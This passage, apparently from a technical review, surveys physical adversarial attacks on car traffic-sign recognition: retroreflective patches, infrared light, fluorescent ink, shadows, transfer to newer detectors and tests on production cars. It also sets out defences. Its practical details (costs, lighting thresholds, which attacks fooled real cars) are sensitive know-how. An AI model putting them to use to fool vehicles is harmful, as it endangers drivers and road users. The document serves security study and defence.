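2. Cover the sheet with a row of long, narrow lenses, each as wide as two strips.
3. From one angle, each lens magnifies only the strips of the first picture. From a different angle, it magnifies only those of the second.

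An attacker could combine "turn left" and "turn right" in this way without knowing anything about the car's network. No defence inside the network would help, because the camera would capture a normal sign.

The driver's and camera's lines of sight should differ by 12.5° to 25° with the lenses the team bought. The team tested three signs with these lenses indoors, using a phone camera 1.9 m away. Lowering the phone from 1.5 m to 0.8 m above the floor changed the viewing angle by 17°, and each time the image was classified as a different sign.

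In a car, the driver's and camera's viewing angles differ by far less than 12.5°. Suppose the driver's eyes are 1.2 m above the road, the camera is at 1.4 m, and the centre of the sign is at 2 m. From 20 m away, the driver looks up at an angle of $\arctan(0.8/20)=2.3°$ and the camera at $\arctan(0.6/20)=1.7°$, a difference of 0.6°. For a difference of 12.5° at that distance, the camera would have to be 4.4 m above or below the driver's eyes.

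Getting closer doesn't solve the problem, because with these heights the difference peaks at about 8°, less than a metre from the sign. The team suggested mounting the sign level with the driver's eyes, but the difference then reaches 12.5° only at 0.9 m from the sign.

Turning the lenses so that the picture changes as the viewer moves from left to right doesn't help much either. If the camera is 40 cm to one side of the driver, their lines of sight to the sign differ by about 1° at 20 m.

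A smaller difference between the two lines of sight could work briefly if the picture changed at an angle exactly between them. But ordinary lens sheets show a mixture of both pictures around that angle, and both viewers soon pass it as the car moves. The attack therefore probably wouldn't work on a road, although it works on a cupboard door.

### Patches that light up in headlights

The retroreflective coating on road signs uses tiny glass beads or prisms to send light back towards its source. In *Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025), Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues used this property to attack sign recognition. They put a white retroreflective patch on a white part of a sign, or a red one on a red part. The patch blends in during daylight, but at night it reflects headlights back towards the car and changes what the camera records.

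The attacker chooses only the patch's position and size. Writing $L$ for the network's confidence in the correct label, the software looks for the patch that minimises the average of

$$L(X_{\text{night}})-L(X_{\text{day}})$$

over many simulated views. A patch that leaves the confidence at 0.9 by day and cuts it to 0.1 at night scores −0.8. The second term keeps the car's reading correct during the day, so that nobody investigates the sign.

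Unlike most sticker tests, this one used patches of random size and position as a control. In simulation, these fooled the networks at most 24% of the time. The computed patches succeeded 68% to 100% of the time in 17 of 20 comparisons, and almost never in the other three, which all involved stop signs and detectors trained on Mapillary or COCO.

How dark it must be for the attack to work depends on the sign. Ma and colleagues measured about 18,000 lux on a sunny day, 7,000 on a cloudy day and 80 at night. The stop-sign patch worked 41.5% of the time at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux, the level about ten minutes before sunset. A much smaller patch on a speed limit sign worked over 90% of the time at up to 4,000 lux. That patch covers about 0.03 m² and would need a little over $2 of the cheapest material tested.

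The team then drove towards the signs at 5 to 25 km/h. The speed limit attack worked in at least 95% of frames at every distance from 50 m to 15 m. The stop-sign attack usually worked in over 90% of frames beyond 35 m, but in only 28% to 78% between 20 m and 15 m. These rates aren't corrected for signs that the network would have missed even without the attack.

The tests on two 2024 cars are better evidence, because Tsuruoka and colleagues tested clean signs as well. They approached a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times with each car, at 5 km/h:

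| Car | Clean sign recognised | Sign with patch recognised | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | 95% | 40% | the display stayed at 50 km/h |
| Nissan E-Note | 90% | 25% | the display changed to 60 km/h |

The patch lowered recognition by 55 and 65 percentage points. For effects this large, 20 runs are enough to rule out luck, although the cars were moving at walking pace. The patch shines in every frame while the headlights are on it, which may explain why it can work against a car that stores any sign it has recognised once.

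The team also asked 50 people to rate from 1 to 5 how unnatural the signs looked. Signs with the patch mostly scored 1.7 to 2.3, compared with 1.8 for unaltered signs and at least 3.7 for earlier stickers. The ratings stayed low in night scenes, when the patch was shining.

As a defence, they put a polarising filter over the headlight and another, turned by 90°, over the camera. Each filter passes only light that vibrates in one direction. The patch returns the headlight's light with its direction of vibration unchanged, so the camera's filter blocks it. A matt surface scrambles the direction, so some of its light gets through. In their tests, the filters reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, except against one speed limit classifier, where it was still 25%.

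But real road signs are retroreflective all over, so the patch might stand out less, and the filters might darken the sign along with the patch. The explanation of the defence is based on a sign with an ordinary matt surface, so both the attack and the defence need testing on signs taken from the road. A night inspection with a torch held at eye level would be simpler than fitting filters to every car.

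### Infrared light

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Colour cameras often have a filter that blocks it. If a camera lacks this filter, an attacker can shine infrared light on a sign to add a bright mark that appears only in the camera's image. *Invisible Reflections* (2024), presented at the security conference NDSS, describes such an attack with an infrared laser.

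Tsuruoka and colleagues point out that light and laser projection needs bulky equipment and an attacker within 25 m of the sign. They also found that retroreflective patches are less sensitive to daylight than earlier light attacks.

Infrared attacks have so far worked only at short range. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* reports average success rates above 90% from almost every camera position between 4 and 9 m from the sign. A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) can't stop in that distance, though a false speed limit could still matter.

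*The Spectrum Strikes Back*, published in June 2026, replaces the laser with a persistence-of-vision display, a moving row of small lights that flash in sequence and that a camera's exposure blends into one picture. Earlier infrared attacks mostly used a fixed pattern or continuous light, and some needed a high-power laser. The display can switch on for one car and change its picture for the next, but someone has to mount it at the sign.

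An infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor stops all of these infrared attacks, though it makes the camera somewhat less sensitive in the dark. The filter is cheap and well understood, so infrared light is the easiest of these threats to remove. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) cite camera makers and research groups as evidence that most commercial cameras already have the filter. However, they were promoting a rival attack, and a general claim about cameras doesn't establish which cars have it.

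### Fluorescent ink

The rival attack uses fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow. An infrared filter can't block the glow, because it is visible light. *ITPATCH* is the first version of *The Fluorescent Veil*, published in 2025.

The software models the ink as coloured circles and searches for their best position, size, colour and opacity using only the network's outputs. In the road tests, the lamp stood 2 m from a 60 cm sign, and the circle had a radius of 14 cm, enough to cover about 17% of a 60 cm square. A Tesla recorded the video, but the team ran its own networks on the footage, so the results don't show how the Tesla would have read the sign.

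An attack counted as successful only if the network read the sign correctly with the lamp off. The results depended strongly on daylight and on what the attacker wanted:

| Light on the sign | False stop sign (YOLO v3) | Hidden sign (YOLO v3) | Wrong label (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.3% | 91.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.2% | 69.2% | 94.3% |
| 3,000 lux | 89.6% | 31.5% | 84.1% |

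Yuan and colleagues write that the false stop sign works even in clear daylight, but 3,000 lux is less than half of what Ma and colleagues measured on a cloudy day. The attack also weakened with speed, as YOLO v3 detected the false stop sign in 98% of frames when the car was standing still and 83% at 15 km/h.

According to the team's demonstration page, drivers notice nothing unusual when the lamp turns a blank sign into a stop sign. That is hard to accept without a test on people, because a glow bright enough for the camera is also visible to drivers. Some ultraviolet lamps also glow purple. The ink gradually became more visible over five days, though the team judged that passing drivers still wouldn't see it. A maintenance crew could find the ink with a small ultraviolet torch.

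### Shadows

The cheapest light attack is to cast a shadow on the sign. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for a triangular shadow that makes a classifier misread a sign. A shadow mostly darkens a surface and changes its colour very little. In 400 photographs, the lightness in the shadow averaged 43% of the lightness beside it, so the team simulated shadows by multiplying the lightness by 0.43.

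Only the positions of the triangle's three corners are left to choose. The search tries many triangles, moves them towards the best ones found so far and stops when the label changes. This took about 91 tries on average for LISA-CNN and 127 for GTSRB-CNN.

The digital success rates were 98.2% and 90.5%. With a weak shadow that left 70% of the lightness, they fell to 72.7% and 66.7%. When the team cast real shadows on signs and moved a camera towards them, the attack worked over 95% of the time. But the targets were the two small classifiers from 2017.

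Zhong and colleagues took whatever wrong label a dark triangle produced first, then searched again for a triangle that produced it more reliably. They didn't choose the wrong label in advance because a dark triangle gives the attacker too little to adjust.

Someone has to hold or fix a card between the sun and the sign, and the shadow moves with the sun, by roughly 25 cm in an hour if the card is a metre from the sign. Trees and lamp posts cast shadows on signs every day, so a carmaker has good reason to train its networks on shadowed signs even if nobody ever attacks one. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) proposes another defence, software that repaints the affected part of the image before it reaches the classifier. The software is also meant to handle infrared spots, laser lines and projected graffiti.

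### What the attacker needs on the spot

| Attack | Needed on site | Who can notice | How long it lasts | Simplest countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered logo or blank sign | a poster | anyone, but it may pass for an advert | until someone removes it | comparison with a map |
| Lenticular sign | a print behind a lens sheet | the driver, who sees almost what the camera sees | until someone removes it | hardly needed at road distances |
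| Retroreflective patch | a patch in the sign's own colour | an inspector, most easily at night | in headlights, until someone removes it | night inspection, or polarising filters |
| Infrared light | a laser or other light source | almost nobody without an infrared camera | while the source is on | infrared-cut filter |
| Fluorescent ink | ink, then an ultraviolet lamp close by | anyone who sees the glow | while the lamp is on | inspection with an ultraviolet torch |
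| Shadow | a card and steady light | anyone who sees the card | until the light moves | training on shadowed signs |

The light attacks let an attacker target one car and leave the sign looking normal for the next, but the attacker has to place equipment near the sign and control it at the right moment. A retroreflective patch needs neither a lamp nor an operator, and it has misled two recent cars, so it is the most worrying of the six attacks for ordinary night driving.

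Yuan and colleagues suggest checking signs against high-definition maps, which would help against every attack in the table. Tsuruoka and colleagues reply that such maps are expensive, cover few places and miss temporary signs. Cost matters less for speed limits, because some cars already carry simpler maps that show speed limits. Temporary signs are a bigger problem, since a car that always trusted its map would ignore a reduced limit at roadworks.

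## Do the attacks carry over to newer detectors?

Researchers built most of the hiding and appearing attacks on YOLO v2, YOLO v3, YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, all of which date from 2020 or earlier. To attack a later network, someone can reuse an old print, which works only if the pattern transfers, or rerun the old method on the new network and print the result. Rerunning should work better because the attacker then has the new network's weights. Both approaches require the method to work for people other than its inventors.

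### Repeating the published results

The teams led by Eykholt, Zhao and Jia never released the code for their hiding attacks on detectors. Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks from the papers, with advice from the original researchers, and tested them on the same detectors at the same distances:

| Hiding attack | Reported success | Reproduced success |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 stickers (2018) | 63.5% | 60.5% |
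| Zhao and colleagues (2019) | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Two of the results were reproduced almost exactly. The rebuilt version of Zhao and colleagues' attack did 24 percentage points better than the original, probably because the settings and photographs were different. Since two versions of the same attack can differ this much, small differences between rival attacks are weak evidence that one is better.

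The original researchers' advice probably helped. Ma and colleagues also tried to rebuild Jia and colleagues' attack, and report that the paper describing it leaves out key details, including the distribution of simulated views.

Published code doesn't solve the problem either. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily a security analyst could repeat the white-box version of GRAPHITE, Feng and colleagues' automated sticker attack. Some settings appeared only in the code, which had faults they had to fix. Their rewrite produced the target label in 75.4% of simulated views, compared with 77.5% for the original.

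That agreement depended on using the original's simulated views. With a different set of 100 views, success fell to 55.0%, so the attack may be tuned too closely to its own simulation. In another digital test, brightening the image cut the success rate from 70% to 35%, and changing the perspective cut it to 23%. Combining five kinds of change, including tilting the patch by 5 degrees, cut it to between 7% and 18%.

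Hamon and Junklewitz also printed patterns on ordinary office paper and stuck them on a real European stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting made little difference, but a small shift in the camera's angle could make the attack succeed or fail. They report no success rate and say they couldn't find a reliable way to make working prints in the time they had. Feng and colleagues' printed stickers worked much more reliably, but those stickers were made with the black-box version, so the two results don't directly conflict.

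### Old prints on newer networks

Wang and colleagues also tested how well the three hiding attacks transfer. They used printed stop signs outdoors, at distances of up to 30 m, and six detectors: YOLO v8, YOLOS, DETR, Mask R-CNN and two versions of Faster R-CNN. YOLOS and DETR are transformers, a design in which any part of the image can directly influence how the network interprets any other part. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack hid the sign, averaged over the six detectors:

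| Distance | RP2 | Zhao and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 36.4% | 20.7% | 29.2% | 28.8% |
| 5–10 m | 32.0% | 26.5% | 36.4% | 31.6% |
| 10–15 m | 29.6% | 37.2% | 29.3% | 32.0% |
| 15–20 m | 46.0% | 42.6% | 34.0% | 40.9% |
| 20–25 m | 61.3% | 54.9% | 45.5% | 53.9% |
| 25–30 m | 50.0% | 51.2% | 40.1% | 47.1% |
| All distances | 42.6% | 38.9% | 35.7% | 39.1% |
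| Transfer rate in the original paper | 18.9% | 46.1% | 89.8% | 51.6% |

The overall average was 39.1%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers, but some attacks' results changed much more, in both directions. RP2 transferred more than twice as well as in 2018, while Jia and colleagues' attack was less than half as successful as reported. The test conditions also differed, so the newer networks may not have caused either change.

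All three attacks worked best at 20–25 m, but the six detectors probably missed some of those signs just because they were small. The paper doesn't report how often the detectors missed a clean sign. Detectors rarely miss a clean stop sign within 10 m, so the rates of about 30% at that range are easier to trust.

Even those rates may have little to do with the computed patterns. At 5–10 m, the RP2 stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2, the detector they were designed for, in only 10.0% of frames, compared with 32.0% for the six other detectors. At 15–20 m, Jia and colleagues' pattern hid the sign in 3.1% of frames from its own target, YOLO v5, and in 34.0% from the others. A pattern shouldn't work better on networks the attacker never used than on its own target. Perhaps the newer detectors perform badly when there is any large sticker on the sign. Testing a blank sticker of the same size would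 have shown whether they do. Zhao and colleagues' attack was more successful on its own target (87.1%) than on the others (38.9%), as expected.

Because the paper averages the six detectors together, it also doesn't show whether YOLO v8 or the transformers resisted better than the older designs.

For appearing attacks, Ma and colleagues give results for each detector. They pasted Zhao and colleagues' 2019 pattern and their own DiffSign pictures into 1,000 simulated scenes, then tested a printed DiffSign poster outdoors in sunshine, head-on and from up to 30 m away. The table shows how often each detector reported a stop sign:

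| Detector | 2019 pattern, simulated | DiffSign, simulated | DiffSign, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 98.6% (source) | 92.8% | 94% |
| YOLO v4 | 0.9% | 78.6% | 64% |
| YOLO v5 | 0.5% | 82.2% (source) | 92% (source) |
| YOLO v11 | 3.0% | 84.4% | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Mask R-CNN | 6.7% | 100% | 98% |
| DETR | 4.3% | 42.0% | 99% |

"Source" marks the detector on which the attackers computed the pattern. The 2019 pattern hardly transferred in this simulation, unlike the printed poster in Zhao and colleagues' own tests. The simulation may understate how well the attacks work, since DETR reported a stop sign in 42% of simulated scenes with DiffSign but in 99% of frames with the printed poster. Ma and colleagues were also promoting a rival attack, which may have biased the comparison.

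The last column is the best evidence from physical tests that a pattern computed on an older detector can fool a newer one. YOLO v11 reported the false sign in at least 95% of frames up to 15 m away, but in only 41% at 20–25 m. DETR reported it in at least 96% of frames at every distance.

DiffSign may transfer well because its pictures tend to keep a stop sign's colour and shape, but that can't be the whole explanation. An earlier attack used the same image description without steering the picture towards a detector's response, and its pictures without the word STOP worked in only 11.9% of simulated scenes against both YOLO v11 and DETR. Ma and colleagues say the reasons for the good transfer remain poorly understood.

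### Newer classifiers

Many recent papers still attack only classifiers. *The Outline of Deception* did so in 2025, and so did MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*. The 2026 paper at least uses newer classifiers. Its authors computed RP2 patterns on GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, then tried them on two ResNets and two transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16:

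| Training data | Images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | clean | 96.0% | 96.1% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| GTSRB | RP2 | 50.4% | 55.3% | 66.9% | 58.9% |
| LISA | clean | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| LISA | RP2 | 51.5% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 43.6% |

The figures are the share of signs each network read correctly. The transformers did better than the ResNets on German signs, but one of them, ViT-B/16, did worst of all on American signs, so a transformer design alone doesn't protect a classifier.

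The same team stuck two printed bars on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of its face, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.6 m. The four networks identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. The paper gives no results for the clean sign or for plain bars in the same places, and any sticker can easily obscure the number on a speed limit sign.

### Rerunning the method on the newer network

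An attacker who can compute a new pattern for a newer detector doesn't need an old one to carry over. The largest test of newly computed patterns on traffic signs is *REAP*, from UC Berkeley and Microsoft. It annotates 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs and records, for each sign, how to tilt, scale and light a digital patch to fit the photograph.

To match the lighting, the software changes each pixel value $P$ of the patch to

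$$P'=\alpha P+\beta.$$

It takes $\beta$ and $\alpha$ from the sign in the photograph. $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and $\alpha$ is the 80th percentile minus $\beta$. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5 on a shaded sign, $\alpha$ is 0.4. A black patch pixel becomes 0.1 and a white one becomes 0.5, so the patch keeps only 40% of its contrast.

The team checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a real sign with and without a printed patch. The simulated patch's pixel values were typically off by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team used the photographs only for this check, so all the attack results are digital.

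The attacks targeted Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLOF, and DINO, a 2022 transformer based on DETR. All three were trained on Mapillary signs, and the attacker had full access to the models. RP2 and another method, DPatch, worked about equally well, so the reported results are mainly for DPatch. Each patch was computed for a type of sign rather than a single photograph, since a real attacker would want a sticker that works on every sign of that type.

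For comparison, they also ran the attack on a simple simulation of the kind earlier papers used, with a drawing of a sign pasted onto random backgrounds. The success rates count signs that the detector missed or mislabelled, leaving out those it had already failed on without a patch:

| Patch size | Scene | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 in | simple simulation | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
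| 10 × 10 in | realistic | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 in | simple simulation | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| 10 × 20 in | realistic | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| two of 10 × 20 in | simple simulation | 99.6% | 100% | 96.4% |
| two of 10 × 20 in | realistic | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

(These results are for signs sorted into 11 groups by shape and size. The paper's text says that the smallest patch raised the miss rate by 8 to 12 percentage points in this version, but its table shows 23 to 32.)

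Realistic scenes lowered the attacks' success rate every time. Lighting had the largest effect, and leaving out the lighting step raised the success rate by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Tilting the patch correctly had a smaller effect. The types of sign also ranked differently in the simple simulation, so no fixed reduction would turn its success rates into realistic ones.

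The team concludes that patch attacks are less of a threat than people had believed. That seems right for the smallest patch, though an attacker who used more than the few dozen photographs allowed per sign type might do better.

The results for the largest patches are harder to interpret. By the team's own sign sizes, two 10 × 20 inch patches together cover about 37% of a stop sign and 58% of a round sign 75 cm across, the most common type in the benchmark. Covering over half of a speed limit sign with blank paper would probably defeat a detector too. Zhao and colleagues' stickers cover 20% to 25% of a stop sign, which is closer to the 19% covered by a single patch, although the team says its largest patches are about the size that Eykholt's and Zhao's teams used.

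DINO looks harder to fool than the other detectors with the two smaller patch sizes. This advantage disappears in the benchmark's version with 100 sign classes, where the smallest patch raised DINO's miss rate from 14.1% to 32.0% and Faster R-CNN's from 4.3% to 15.4%.

No one seems to have published a physical test of a sign pattern computed on a transformer detector, or of any printed sign pattern against RT-DETR (a fast transformer detector) or YOLO26. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) gives one reason why researchers still use older networks. It uses older YOLO versions, Faster R-CNN and SSD for its main comparisons because earlier papers did, and adds RT-DETR2, YOLO v8 and YOLO v11 only as extras.

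Research on pedestrian detection suggests that attackers could benefit from computing the pattern on a transformer. In *AdvSerial* (2026), patches computed on a transformer called D-DETR succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO detectors. Patches computed on YOLO detectors succeeded 16% to 62% of the time against D-DETR and 4% to 30% against Faster R-CNN. If the same holds for signs, the transfer tests on stop signs may underestimate what an attacker could do, because all of those patterns were computed on older kinds of detector.

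### Models that combine vision and language

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such models to recognize signs, keep a car in its lane and detect vehicles. Attacks reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks by 33% to 74%, but reduced that of the vision-language models by less than 8% on average.

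These averages cover all three tasks, so they don't show how well the models recognize attacked signs. The tests also used attacks that weren't in the training data, which is different from testing against an attacker who computes a pattern on the model itself.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models directly, using only the models' outputs. They placed patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in the CARLA simulator and tried to make three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, recommend dangerous actions, such as accelerating instead of braking at a pedestrian crossing. Patches worked in 78.5% to 89.1% of frames against the model they were designed for, and in 64.7% to 79.4% against the other two.

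The team thinks the patches transfer because two of the models use related image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for the language model. The evidence for this is thin, because OmniDrive has a different encoder but scored 0.81 for vulnerability to other models' patches, almost the same as Dolphins' 0.82.

None of these patches was on a traffic sign, and nobody printed them. There appears to be no physical test of an adversarial sign against a vision-language model. These models can also read ordinary words on a poster, so small perturbations probably aren't the only risk.

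### What might make newer designs easier or harder to fool

Few experiments isolate the effect of a single design change, so most explanations of why some detectors are harder to fool are conjecture. One possible reason is better training. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of patches on traffic lights, found YOLO v7 slightly easier to fool than YOLO v8. It attributes the difference to the newer version's more varied training images and stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from relying too much on any one detail. But the two versions also differ in other ways, so training may not be the cause.

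Transformers could be more or less vulnerable to these attacks than older detectors. Because they combine information from the whole image, they might use the pole and the junction to recognise a sign whose face is partly covered. But combining information this way could also let a small patch disrupt how they process everything around it.

The newest YOLO versions and DETR-style detectors output one box per object. A hiding attack might be easier against them because it has only one strong box to suppress, but it might fail if the detector outputs another box as soon as the first one's score drops. Nobody seems to have tested this on signs.

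A sign should be harder to hide from a detector that recognizes small objects better, because the pattern has to start working from farther away. The same improvement could help an appearing attack, since the car would detect the false sign earlier and have more time to react to it.

Finally, developers increasingly start from the same large public models instead of training from scratch. If a carmaker does this, an attacker could compute patterns on the public model, which would probably match the car's network more closely than any surrogate in these tests.

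## Academic attacks tried on cars on the market

An attacker who wants to fool a production car usually has to compute the pattern on a public detector and hope that it also works on the car. Wang and colleagues ran the largest test of such hiding attacks on real cars and presented it in February 2025 at NDSS, a security conference. Earlier tests, including the one by Jia and colleagues, had each used a single car model.

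### Four cars on a rooftop

The team borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They won't say which four, only that the cars are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both.

They tested their own reproductions of three hiding attacks: the RP2 stickers, Zhao and colleagues' 2019 attack and Jia and colleagues' 2022 attack. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. The surrogates were trained on COCO for stop signs and on ARTS for speed limit signs. With six altered signs of each type and five pairings of a car and a sign type, there were 30 combinations to test.

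The team put the signs on the roof of a multi-storey car park and drove past each one three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on sunny afternoons. No map could have included these signs, so the results depended only on the cameras.

An attack succeeded if the dashboard didn't show the right sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that means before the car passes the sign. For a speed limit sign, it means as the car passes, because all three cars that support these signs displayed the limit only once they were halfway past. The table shows how many of the three runs succeeded:

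| Attack | Surrogate | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, 25 mph | C3, 25 mph | C4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jia and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

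Two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The cars recognised the clean signs in every run.

The 6.7% understates what a patient attacker could do, since anyone with a colour printer can make all six stop signs and keep the one that works. By that count, the attacks fooled one of the two cars that read stop signs and none of the three that read speed limits. The attacker would have to test the signs, because nothing in the earlier papers predicted which would work. RP2 had the lowest published transfer rate of the three attacks, while Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest but failed in all 30 of its runs. Neither surrogate was consistently better.

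It isn't clear why C2 was so easy to fool. Wang and colleagues suggest that carmakers may tune their systems to avoid false alarms, which would make signs easier to hide, or that a car's network may be years behind research models. They think C2's maker may have tuned the detection of speed limit signs separately, since the same car resisted every attack on those. Nobody tried a plain sticker of the same size on C2, so its stop-sign detection may simply work poorly when a sign is partly covered.

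Each combination was run only three times, but none gave a mixed result. If the 28 unsuccessful stickers had each worked on even one drive in five, about half of them should have succeeded at least once in three runs, but none did. So most of them probably had very little effect on these cars, at least at walking pace in good light.

The team also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is too high, because the figure is the sales share of all five brands, one of which the team didn't test. Leaving that brand out gives between 19% and 30%, depending on which one it was, and even this assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells.

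### Cars that remember signs

While looking for a reason for the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that some of the cars kept a sign in memory long after it had gone. They tested this with ordinary signs:

1. Park the car and show it a sign at the roadside ahead for 1 or 3 seconds.
2. Hide the sign and wait for 20, 40 or 60 seconds.
3. Drive past the place where the sign had been and watch the dashboard.

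A car that stores a stop sign in memory keeps the icon on until it passes the sign's location, then clears it. For a speed limit sign, the car shows nothing while it waits, then displays the limit as it drives past. C2, C3 and C4 did this in every trial, including those with a one-second display and a one-minute wait, but C1 never did.

Object tracking typically keeps an object for at most 3 seconds after it is last detected. These three cars instead use spatial memorisation, which seems to store a sign's type and position until the car has passed it. This design makes sense for a driver aid, since a lorry can block the camera's view of a sign that the driver still has to obey. The team writes that the cars retain signs "regardless of time", but the longest wait they tested was one minute.

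If a car stores a sign in memory after recognising it once, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach. The same memory makes an appearing attack easier, because the car has to recognise the false sign only once.

### Two scores that allow for memory

If an attack never works in the far half of a car's approach and always works in the near half, its per-frame success rate is 50%, whether it hides a real sign or makes a fake one appear. A car that remembers the signs it detects will recognise the real sign in the far half and keep it in memory, so the hiding attack succeeds 0% of the time. It will also store the fake sign in the near half, so the appearing attack succeeds 100% of the time.

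Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. Let $d$ be the distance from which the detector recognises a clean sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the shortest time the car needs to memorise a sign. During that time the car travels $vt$, so the approach contains

$$m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

stretches of road, each long enough for the car to memorise the sign. If $f_j$ is the attack's success rate in stretch $j$, a hiding attack has to succeed in the first stretch and the next and all the others, so the rates multiply:

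$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j.$$

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch. The chance of that is the product of the failure rates, and the rest is success:

$$\mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

A hiding attack must succeed in every stretch, while an appearing attack needs to succeed in only one. With a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, a hiding attack succeeds overall $0.5^5=3.1\%$ of the time and an appearing attack $1-0.5^5=96.9\%$ of the time. Even with a 90% success rate in each stretch, a hiding attack succeeds overall only 59% of the time, while an appearing attack with a 10% rate succeeds 41% of the time. At equal rates, an appearing attack can never do worse than a hiding attack, because an attack that succeeds in every stretch has also succeeded in at least one.

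Researchers usually measure success in distance bins, such as 5 to 10 m, which won't match the stretches exactly. The published formula therefore gives each of the $n$ bins a weight equal to the number of stretches that fit into it:

$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{d/(nvt)}.$$

$d/n$ is the width of a bin, so a 5 m bin counts twice if the car needs 2.5 m to memorise a sign, and counts as half if it needs 10 m.

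### RP2's stickers worked through

The RP2 stop-sign stickers hid the sign from YOLO v2, the detector they were designed for, at these rates:

| 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 56.8% |

At 25 mph a car covers 11.2 m a second. If it needs 0.45 seconds to memorise a sign, each stretch is 5 m long and each bin counts once:

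$$0.418\times0.100\times0.238\times0.654\times0.999\times1.000=0.0065.$$

The stickers hide the sign in 56.8% of frames but on only 0.7% of drives. The two far bins barely affect the product.

The answer depends heavily on the speed and the memory time:

| Speed | Time to memorise | Length of a stretch | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.25 s | 2.8 m | 0.01% |
| 25 mph | 0.45 s | 5.0 m | 0.7% |
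| 25 mph | 0.90 s | 10.1 m | 8% |
| 35 mph | 1.00 s | 15.6 m | 20% |
| 5 mph | 1.00 s | 2.2 m | 0.001% |

Nobody outside the car companies knows the real memory time. The shortest display in the experiment was one second, which was always long enough, so the real time could be much lower. Wang and colleagues average the score over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memory times from 0.05 to 1 second, which gives 6.6% for RP2. Applying the formula directly to the same settings gives just under 5%. The difference probably arises because the team takes a plain average of the bins when one stretch covers several of them. Over 90% of that lower figure comes from memory times longer than half a second, so the stickers would hardly ever work on cars that memorise signs faster than that.

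### The earlier attacks rescored

The same calculation lowers the scores of all three hiding attacks:

| Hiding attack | Per frame, white-box | SysHA, white-box | SysHA, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 11.0% |

Zhao and colleagues' attack keeps about half its score because it is not very weak at any distance. Jia and colleagues' attack works well at close range, but its 3.1% between 15 and 20 m is low enough to ruin its score.

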